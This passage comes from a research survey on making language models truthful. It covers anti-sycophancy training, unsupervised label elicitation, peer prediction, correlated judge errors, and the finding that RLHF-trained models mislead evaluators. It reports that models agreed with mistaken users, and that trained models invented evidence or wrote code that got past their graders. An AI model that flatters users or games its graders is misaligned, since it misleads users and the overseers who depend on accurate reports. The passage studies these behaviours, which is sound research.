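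A second version trains the model's internal activations instead of its answers. While the model reads the part of the prompt that follows the opinion, its activations have to match those it had without the opinion. Irpan and colleagues compared both versions with preference pairs, in which the preferred response was the model's answer without the opinion and the rejected one was its answer with it. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion:

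| Model | Before training | Consistent answers | Consistent activations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Training on consistent answers had little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion. But training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered that accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

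Consistency training teaches the model to answer as if the user hadn't given an opinion. It doesn't need an answer key for the model's responses, but it preserves the model's mistakes along with its correct answers. Ignoring the user's opinion is right only if it contains no useful information. Both the training and the test used only wrong suggestions, so the test couldn't detect a model that had learned to ignore users altogether. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much.

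Beigi and colleagues instead trained models to reason before they accept or reject a user's claim. In the first stage of their method, SMART, a search generates many lines of reasoning for each question and explores more alternatives where the model is uncertain. Each step earns a reward for reducing the model's uncertainty about the answer, and a line of reasoning that ends in the right answer earns a further reward of 1. In the second stage, reinforcement learning makes the high-reward reasoning more likely.

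If a step takes the model from 50–50 between two answers to 90–10, its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, and the step receives a reward of 0.53 before any rescaling. According to the formula, the step would receive the same reward if the model had become 90% sure of the wrong answer. Only the reward for the final answer therefore favors correct answers over confident wrong ones.

When users challenged a correct answer, SMART raised accuracy from 12–18% to 50–60%, about the same as without a challenge. GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer, reached 31–45%. The improvement depended partly on the wording of the challenge. LLaMA2's accuracy was 51.6% with the wording used in training, "I don't think that's right, are you sure", but 38.9% with "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect".

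### Why the mix of examples matters

If every user in the training data is wrong, a model can get a perfect score by always disagreeing, without knowing any facts. Compare three ways of responding to users who ask whether they are right:

| Model's behavior | Score if every user is wrong | Score if half the users are right |
|---|---|---|
| Always disagrees | 100% | 50% |
| Always agrees | 0% | 50% |
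| Checks the claim and judges it correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |

If the training data contains only mistaken users, training favors a model that always disagrees over one that checks whether the user is right. Checking is clearly better when the data has a balanced mix of mistaken and correct users. If correct agreement and correct disagreement earn the same reward, then by the threshold formula from the analysis of Redbird's proposal, a model should disagree when the user is more likely wrong than right, which is always the case when every user in the data is mistaken.

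In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, published in April, Pandey (2026) trained models on a balanced set of 1,000 preference pairs made from trivia questions. In half of the pairs, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether it was correct, and the preferred response disagreed and gave the right answer. In the other half, the user proposed the right answer and the preferred response agreed. The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

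The rate at which Mistral-7B agreed with mistaken users fell from 28% to 2%, and Gemma-2-2B's rate fell from 52% to 28%. The test set had only 100 examples, half of them with a mistaken user. These rates leave out users who were right, so they don't establish that the models could now tell mistaken users from correct ones. Balanced training data discourage a model from always disagreeing, but a test still has to include users who are right.

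### Representing the mistake but agreeing anyway

A sycophantic model might fail to notice that the user is wrong, or it might detect the error and agree anyway. Pandey looked for evidence in the attention heads of 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Attention heads are components that pass information between different parts of a text. Many of the heads whose output differed most between true and false statements also differed most between correct and mistaken users.

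In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the shared heads made the model agree with mistaken users more often in a separate test, 81% of the time instead of 28%. Its accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore helped the model disagree with mistaken users, but it could judge facts without them. In the largest models, other components apparently did the same job, so the evidence that these heads were necessary is weaker there.

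The anti-sycophancy training changed the models' behavior without removing this signal. Pandey trained a simple classifier to detect mistaken users from a model's activations, then tested whether it could also tell false statements from true ones. For Mistral, its AUC was 0.84 both before and after the training. Similarly, when Meta updated Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3, the larger model's rate of agreement with mistaken users fell from 39% to 3.5%, but most of the same heads still carried the signal.

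This suggests that the training changed how models use information they already had, which makes the improvement look fragile, because a prompt might make the model agree with mistaken users again. But the paper's title is slightly overstated. An AUC of 0.84 means that the classifier ranks a true statement as more suspicious than a false one 16% of the time. Even when the signal is right, it may reflect only doubt about a claim, which is compatible with deferring to the person making it.

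### When the user is right

Training against sycophancy can make a model reject good corrections. To measure this, Beigi and colleagues collected 1,000 cases in which a model had given a wrong answer. They repeated each question and added that the user thought the answer was the correct one but wasn't sure. They then counted how often the model accepted it. The table compares the results with the models' accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer:

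| Method | Mistral: accuracy despite a wrong suggestion | Mistral: accepts a right suggestion | Qwen2.5: accuracy despite a wrong suggestion | Qwen2.5: accepts a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting to reason step by step, no training | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Synthetic examples | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

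Before training on the synthetic examples, the models came fairly close to accepting every suggestion, right or wrong, as a complete sycophant would. The training made them reject more of the wrong suggestions but accept far fewer of the right ones. Beigi and colleagues describe the synthetic data as promoting disagreement with incorrect claims, which would explain the overcorrection if the data included few users who were right.

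SMART improved resistance the most and kept acceptance high. This is good evidence that the trade-off isn't inevitable, at least on questions like those used in training. However, the comparison doesn't include acceptance rates for the original models without the step-by-step prompt.

### Pressure and evidence

A right suggestion from an unsure user is still only a suggestion. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, argue that what matters is whether the user offers a reason to change the answer. Their study, published in August, separates two behaviors:

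- Unsupported yielding: the model gives a right answer and abandons it when the user suggests a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?"
- Rational updating: the model gives a wrong answer and corrects it after reading a note that supports the right one.

Before any training, three of the four open models yielded in 50% to 74% of cases on average. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, yielded in 17%. All four corrected 54% to 64% of their mistakes when they saw a reference note, and fewer, 40% to 56%, when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

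Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train each model to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of fact-checking questions, the changes in percentage points were:

| Training | Yields to pressure | Accepts a reference note | Accepts the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
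| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training the model only to resist pressure made it much less likely to accept evidence, and this loss was larger than the gain in resistance. Training it on examples of both resisting pressure and accepting evidence avoided nearly all of the loss and kept most of the gain, which is a strong argument for including both.

Joint training failed to improve both behaviors in 7 of the 16 combinations of four models and four sets of questions. Three of the failures involved Qwen3-8B, which had been the most resistant to pressure. Training this model only to resist pressure made it yield more on all four sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also resisted most wrong suggestions beforehand, got worse when Irpan and colleagues trained it on preference pairs. Perhaps a model that rarely yields provides few useful examples of the mistake to train on.

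The trade-off may arise because yielding to pressure and updating on evidence use some of the same components. Ma and colleagues ranked each model's neurons and attention heads by how much they contributed to each behavior on one set of questions. Of the top 50 for yielding, 32 to 45 neurons and 26 to 35 attention heads were also in the top 50 for updating. The average changes in activations caused by pressure and by evidence also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated).

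Some of this similarity may be trivial, because the team measured both changes against a conversation with no second message, so both include the effects of reading any reply at all. The behavior of the trained models is more convincing evidence of a connection. When the team removed the overlap between the two directions before using them to steer the models, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36, a modest gain that varied by model.

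### Sycophancy as ordinary updating

If models revise their answers in response to all sorts of claims, some sycophancy may have little to do with pleasing the user. The October study by Shapira and colleagues tested this by keeping the wrong suggestion the same and changing who made it. Models followed users more often than they followed a neutral third party, but they followed apparently credible sources, such as experts and textbooks, far more often still. They were also more likely to adopt a source's answer when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy. When a user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly adopted the source's.

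The team also told the models who would see their answers. In one version, the user would see the answer and could reply. In the other, only an independent grader would see it. If the models agreed in order to win the user's approval, they should have agreed less in the second version, but the user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both.

This is evidence against the model deliberately trying to please whoever is watching, but the behavior could still come from human ratings. Training that rewards agreement could teach a model to give users' claims too much weight in general. That habit would persist when the user isn't watching, because it doesn't depend on the model considering who the grader is in each conversation.

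Finally, Shapira and colleagues edited two open models by setting 1,000 weights, out of billions, to zero. They chose weights that contributed to sycophantic answers but seemed unimportant for other tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of giving way to users on new questions fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, while zeroing 1,000 similar weights at random had no effect. The model's general abilities hardly changed, but it became less responsive to reliable sources, even when they were correcting its mistakes. When the team selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same.

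Flattery may be a different problem from factual sycophancy. The study found no consistent sign that the components behind factual sycophancy also cause models to overpraise users' work or excuse their behavior. Teaching a chatbot to reject false trivia answers might therefore do little about the flattery that GPT-4o's users complained about.

For factual claims, the right amount of deference depends on how reliable the user is. Suppose a model gives answer A a 70% probability and answer B 30%, and a user says the answer is B. If such users are right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, the probability of B becomes

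(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

and the model should switch to B. If they are right only half the time, the probability stays at 30% and the model should keep its answer.

In balanced pairs, users are right exactly half the time, so on yes-or-no questions their opinions carry no information about the answer, and a model does best in training by ignoring them. This is a weakness because real users know a great deal about their own jobs, illnesses and hometowns, and often have evidence that the model lacks. To reward a model for judging when to defer, the training examples would need to include users with varying expertise and evidence, who are right more often when they have more of both.

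## Rewards that use no trusted labels

Training chatbots to disagree with mistaken users depends on questions with known answers. Some other methods need no trusted labels and instead reward an answer for being consistent with other answers, from the same model or from different ones.

### Labels that predict one another

In internal coherence maximization (ICM), a pretrained language model labels a set of examples by itself, and developers then train the model on those labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, designed the method to find labels that are easy to guess from one another. The score for a set of labels D is

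U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the "mutual predictability" of the labels. For each example, the model sees all the other examples with their labels and estimates the probability of that example's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same math problem as "true". The weight α usually starts at 50.

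One of their illustrations has four claims. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The third is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse. With made-up probabilities, three ways of labeling them might score as follows:

| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the others | 50 × P(D) | I(D) | Score |
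|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first set beats the second because a single idea, harmlessness, explains all its labels. But calling everything true scores higher still. A pattern that never varies is the easiest to predict, and the penalty for two contradictions (each counted in both orders) is too small to make up for it. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so their search also removes them directly:

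1. Give random labels to eight examples.
2. Pick an example, with or without a label, and give it the label the model considers most likely in light of all the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples involved and choose the pair that scores highest.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/T).

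T, the "temperature", starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept when T is 10 but only a 0.7% chance when T is 1. The search can therefore move away from a bad set of labels early on, and later it rarely accepts changes that lower the score this much. Starting from eight wrong labels instead of random ones made the result only moderately worse.

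### ICM against human labels

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with other sources of labels for Llama 3 models. The tasks were to check solutions to school mathematics problems, judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (from a benchmark called TruthfulQA), choose the better of two chatbot responses, and decide which of two blog posts a man had written. The models reached these accuracies:

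| Task | Correct labels | Crowd workers' labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Chatbot responses | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Blog posts | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The results on the blog posts are the best evidence that ICM can do better than human labelers. Five annotators chose the right post only 60% of the time, so a model could not have reached 80% by imitating them. The correct answers came from what the bloggers had reported about themselves, so they didn't depend on anyone's judgment of the posts.

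The chatbot comparisons are harder to interpret because the test labels were majority votes among four people. A score of 68.0% means that the model predicted the majority's preference better than a model trained on individual workers' choices did. It could have done this either by recognizing good responses or by predicting what raters usually like.

The team also used ICM at a larger scale, to label 5,000 pairs of responses with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train a chatbot. On average, the chatbot's responses scored about as well as those of a chatbot trained with high-quality human labels, though they scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model gave the scores, so they don't measure whether the responses were true.

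ICM fails when nothing in the task indicates the intended concept to the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better, and it did no better than guessing. They write that people would still have to describe the task or supply written principles, because ICM gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

### How much of ICM is necessary?

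Much simpler methods get most of the same benefit. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels into the model's prompt. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labeled ones. The examples apparently help the model recognize the task even when their labels are wrong.

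They also tried "bootstrapping", in which the model's predictions in one round become the labeled examples in the next. Bootstrapping combined with a ban on contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap, without searching for mutually predictable labels. In a comment on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the forum post that announced ICM, a researcher who supervised this follow-up said the results had made them more doubtful that mutual predictability explained ICM's performance.

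The team had trouble reproducing ICM itself. With the original code, the accuracy of ICM's labels for chatbot responses rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled 256 examples. Without correct labels to measure accuracy against, developers could not have known when to stop the search.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA test leaks information about the labels. One question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and the possible answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The contradiction rule used the benchmark's own labels, so the false answers had to receive the same label. If the model knew that London was wrong, the rule meant that Rome and Moscow had to be labeled wrong too. The 90.9% in the table may therefore be too high.

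Finally, unsupervised methods can match training on correct labels more easily when there is little data. When the team increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, and most gained nothing or collapsed. The team suggests that large amounts of correctly labeled data add new knowledge to a model, whereas unsupervised methods mainly bring out knowledge it already has. The team did not test ICM on the larger sets.

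### Paying answers for predicting other answers

Peer prediction uses several models instead of one. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted the idea from economics, where researchers have long studied how to get honest reports from people whose answers nobody can check.

In a presentation, Qiu and colleagues introduce the work by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people answer three, the ratio of the radii, but the correct answer is four, because going around the large circle adds a turn. The question appeared on the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance test, and the person who set it got the answer wrong.

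Someone who knows that the answer to a puzzle is four can often guess that other people will say three, but someone who believes it is three is unlikely to guess that anybody will say four. A person who couldn't solve the puzzle could therefore identify the better solver by asking each to predict the other's answer.

The method for language models has "participants", which answer a question, and an "expert", which predicts their answers. The expert can be much weaker than the participants. For each pair of participants, say Alice and Bob, the expert estimates the probability of Bob's answer before and after seeing Alice's. Alice earns

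log P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer)

If Alice's answer raises the expert's probability for Bob's answer from 0.2 to 0.6, she earns ln 3, or about 1.10. If it instead lowers the probability to 0.1, she loses about 0.69, and if it leaves the probability unchanged, she earns nothing. Her total score combines these amounts for all the other participants and, if there are several, all the experts.

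To see why honesty can pay, consider yes-or-no questions for which both answers are equally likely. Alice and Bob are each right 80% of the time, independently, and Bob answers honestly. Their honest answers match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. An expert who knows this gives Bob's answer a probability of 0.5 at first. After seeing Alice's, it gives the same answer 0.68 and the opposite answer 0.32. Alice's average earnings are then:

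- if she answers honestly, 0.68 × ln(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × ln(0.32/0.5) = +0.066
- if she answers at random, −0.069
- if she always gives the opposite of what she believes, −0.205

But if Alice and Bob both reverse every answer, they still match 68% of the time and each earns +0.066. Alice does best by answering honestly if Bob does, but the reward alone can't show whether both are honest or both are lying in the same way.

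### What the honesty theorem guarantees

The first theorem in Qiu and colleagues' paper assumes that all participants and experts share a "prior", meaning they hold the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. If they do, it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for everyone to be honest, meaning that no participant or expert can expect a higher reward from being the only one to change strategy. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected reward, although some, such as the one in which participants and experts both lie, can give an equal one.

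Real models don't have identical beliefs. A second theorem lets them differ, as long as the differences are bounded and all the beliefs come from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts. Each group must have at least

(16(I + L) / ε) × log((I + L)/ε + A/δ)

members. Here I limits how strongly one answer can predict another, L limits how much two beliefs can differ, A is the number of possible answers, ε is the most that anyone can gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I and L at 1, four possible answers, ε at 0.1 and δ at 5%, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. The experiments used far fewer, so their success doesn't follow from this theorem.

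In both theorems, a participant is honest if it reports its "personal answer", the one it believes, even if that answer is false. If most participants wrongly believe that the circle rotates three times, reporting this belief counts as honest and can earn a high reward.

Suppose the expert initially gives Bob a 60% chance of answering "three". If Alice also says "three", the expert raises this to 80%, and if she says "four", the expert lowers it to 40%. When Bob says "three", Alice earns ln(0.8/0.6) = +0.29 if she gave the wrong answer, "three", and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 if she gave the right one, "four". She earns more for the right answer only if she also tells the expert something that helps it predict Bob's. If she explains the extra turn and mentions that most people forget it, the expert might raise its estimate for "three" to 90%, and she would earn ln(0.9/0.6) = +0.41.

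### Training an 8-billion-parameter model

Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction could restore a model's honesty. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used direct preference optimization on 120,000 pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score. The scores came from four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert with only 135 million parameters.

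Peer prediction training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on scores from an AI judge that rated each answer directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. But it hardly changed the accuracy of the ordinary Llama model. The experiment shows that the reward can undo deception, but provides little evidence that it can correct honest mistakes.

The team also tested how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. Direct judging became worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times as large as the judge. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert.

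Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror, with one participant as the defendant and another as an informant. The informant's testimony matters little to a capable juror, who can work out much of the case alone, but a weak juror depends on it. An honest informant therefore helps a weak juror a lot, while a lying one does a lot of damage, and the informants' scores reflect this difference.

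A weak expert may be good at detecting lies without being good at detecting mistakes. In another test, the team measured how strongly the scores correlated with whether answers were right:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong result tend to be low, so the small positive values aren't alarming. The negative ones are worse, because they mean wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

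Peer prediction can also fail if too many participants lie. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants lied, and the results were unclear when three did. The theorems cover only one participant changing strategy, not several coordinating.

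### Truth against more prominent features

The tests of ICM used tasks where truth was probably the most obvious thing for the labels to be about. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where something else is more obvious. It tests bootstrapping, a related method that takes less compute, instead of ICM itself, along with methods that examine a model's activations.

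The best known of these is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and others introduced in 2022. CCS presents a claim twice, once followed by "Yes, this is true" or a similar phrase and once by its opposite. It trains a probe, a simple classifier, to turn the model's activations into a probability that each version is correct. Call these probabilities p₁ and p₂. The loss is

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

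The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second rewards confidence. A pair of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't determine which answer means "true". It can also be low for any other feature that reverses between the two versions, such as whether a character in the prompt would agree.

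Canavan and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which trains on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the model will apply the same idea of truth to hard ones. Christiano and colleagues had the same hope when they planned to train the vault's reporter on simple break-ins. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and applied it to the other tasks.

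In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The team picked one of the two at random and gave it an irrelevant feature:

- a line in the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer, which lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points
- extra punctuation, such as exclamation marks, changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points
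- a change to the past or future tense changed it by less than 2 points for most methods

The team suggests that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most prominent of these features to the model. The professor was right only half the time, so the opinion carried no information.

The next test used statements by politicians and others that a fact-checking website had rated. Each statement had a label for whether it was true and an unrelated label for whether it was left-wing. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers mostly matched it. When the prompt was about factual correctness, the answers still matched political leaning better than truth for every method except a group that combined many probes.

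The same thing happened with online comments that could be toxic, sexually explicit or both. Even when the prompt asked about sexual content, all the methods except bootstrapping matched the labels for toxicity about as well or better.

These tests may have favored the unsupervised probes. CCS doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so the team chose whichever direction gave the better result, which requires correct labels.

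### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Developers who want to detect malicious code will mostly have examples of safe code. Canavan and colleagues simulated this situation with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only easy-to-hard generalization had an AUC above 0.75. Its probe, which never trained on these sequences, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

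One cause of such failures is a preparatory step in CCS. To remove the effect of the words "yes" and "no", CCS takes the activation for each "yes" version and subtracts the average over all of them, then does the same for "no". If all the training claims are true, every "yes" version is correct and every "no" version is wrong, so the subtraction also removes the difference between correct and wrong. The same argument applies if all the claims are false. On mathematics, CCS did much worse when all the training solutions were right, as expected, but surprisingly did as well as usual or better when they were all wrong.

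The team then mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions intermediate scores. The team measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics, where 100% is ideal and 50% means a method treats the two alike. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%. According to a summary by Canavan and colleagues, bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Other methods learned to distinguish mathematics from politics instead of identifying which answers were correct.

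Canavan and colleagues tried combining methods, but no combination worked reliably on all the tests. They built ensembles of up to 256 probes, weighted by how often the probes agreed with one another or by how well they did on the easy number comparisons. They also trained single probes on the CCS loss and the easy labeled questions together. Some of the ensembles avoided the political-leaning mistake but not the toxicity mistake.

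The easy number comparisons were very different from most of the tasks, which may explain why they helped so little. In a reply to a comment, one of the Shrivastava team wrote that training on easy cases doesn't work that well when the hard cases differ enough from them. The same researcher wrote that a technique that solved 90% of the problem on realistic stress tests, including tests built by other people, would be worth using wherever a 90% solution helps.

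### A consistent account of what people believe

The stress tests matter here because a set of beliefs can be coherent without being true. A model could label claims by whether most people would accept them, including superstitions about broken mirrors. These labels need not contradict one another, and a model that has learned a lot about people can predict each from the rest. The human simulator's answers about the vault would be coherent in the same way.

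In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) deliberately used ICM to predict opinions. They asked a Llama model how people in a given country or political group would answer survey questions, and used ICM to label the example answers in the prompt. With these examples, the model predicted the most common answer in a country 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from the surveys. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. With labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, the model scored about eight percentage points lower on both.

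This result shows that ICM's score works as well for finding what people believe as for finding what is correct. The prompts named the group, so the result isn't evidence that ICM drifts towards popular opinion when prompted for the truth. The labels ICM produces depend on how the developers word the task and on which pattern is easiest for the pretrained model to continue.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They argue that when nobody supplies labels, the useful information comes from the pretrained model. They call a set of answers coherent if it has a short description under the pretrained model, and prove that favoring coherent answers works well when the model closely approximates the process that generates the correct ones. That condition fails if a common misconception has a shorter description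 under the model than the truth does.

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to tell which pattern a model has found. One commenter on the ICM announcement repeated the TruthfulQA experiment and periodically asked the system to explain its labels. It described one group as factually correct, scientifically supported or suitably qualified, and the other as myths and oversimplifications. This could describe either truth or what an educated fact-checker would approve of, and the two would give nearly the same labels on TruthfulQA. When the commenter tried a set of moral dilemmas, the system separated restraint and principle from assertiveness and duty, which isn't a division into right and wrong.

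The researchers don't claim to have solved this problem. In the same discussion, the researcher who supervised the follow-up wrote that ICM's value would depend on how it handles cases where an AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge, because the techniques may fail when a false belief is widespread and consistent. Canavan and colleagues add that such failures could go unnoticed, since developers would use these methods where they have no correct labels to test them against.

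Peer prediction has a related gap in that it doesn't reward information only one participant has. If Alice knows something that neither Bob nor the expert has any information about, reporting it can't help the expert predict Bob's answer. A model that alone detected that the diamond was fake would therefore get no reward for reporting it. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and diverse group, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one who knows. They consider this remedy, and the similar one for collusion, closer to a rule of thumb than a robust solution.

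### Mistakes that models share

A large group of models may not be diverse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one.

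*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found less overlap on a broader collection of benchmarks, where two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often. Using models from different companies reduced the overlap only slightly.

In the worst case, every model gives the same wrong answer, which no measure of agreement can detect. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the probability of this the "shared-error floor". Suppose five models all fail on the same 10% of questions, and each independently has an 87% chance of choosing the most tempting wrong answer when it fails. All five will choose that answer on about half of those questions (0.87⁵), or about 5% of all questions.

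*Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes a partial remedy called CorrFilter, which gives less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated. This can keep five similar judges from counting as five independent ones. But estimating these correlations requires some examples with trusted labels, and if all the judges give the same wrong answer, reducing their weight doesn't reveal the right one.

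## Models that learn what their graders miss

When a grader misses an error, the wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one. In principle, this can teach a model which errors its grader tends to miss. Several experiments since 2024 have tested whether this happens in practice, and one of the best known had serious flaws.

### Selection for undetected errors

Training can increase the share of a model's answers that contain errors its grader misses, even if the model has no information about the grader. Suppose 50% of a model's answers to some hard questions are right, 45% contain errors that the grader catches, and 5% contain errors that it misses. Training discourages the caught errors until they disappear and reinforces all the other answers equally. The right answers and the missed errors keep their ratio of 50 to 5, so about 91% of the answers are now right and 9% contain missed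 errors.

This is a large improvement, but errors the grader misses have become almost twice as common, and they are now the only errors left. The grader used to approve one wrong answer in ten and now approves all of them, even though no single answer has become more deceptive.

The outcome is much worse when the model can't find the right answer. If the grader catches the errors in 90% of the model's answers and misses the errors in the other 10%, the same training leaves only answers with errors that the grader misses.

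Training can also produce errors that the model didn't make before. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online debate, one participant argues that accidental misrepresentations could develop into sophisticated deception, because training discourages the versions that raters catch and reinforces the versions they miss.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They used two tasks:

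- **Reading:** the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- **Programming:** the model wrote a program to solve a hard problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

For the reading task, the team trained one model with a general reward model, based on people's choices between chatbot responses, and another with a reward model based on human judgments of this task. For programming, the team had noticed that evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they approximated this limited checking by rewarding the model when its program passed the two easiest official tests.

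The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which:

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

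The models' real accuracy hardly improved, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the disappearance of easy mistakes doesn't explain the increase. After training, the reading models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators thought of.

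### What the re-examination found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the reading models rarely had a chance to answer correctly, because the code cut each story off after 482 tokens and the average story has about 5,000. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story.

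Neither the model nor its grader could usually identify the right answer, so training could reward little except a persuasive argument. In Chandna and colleagues' reproduction, the trained models defaulted to a single letter about 98% of the time.

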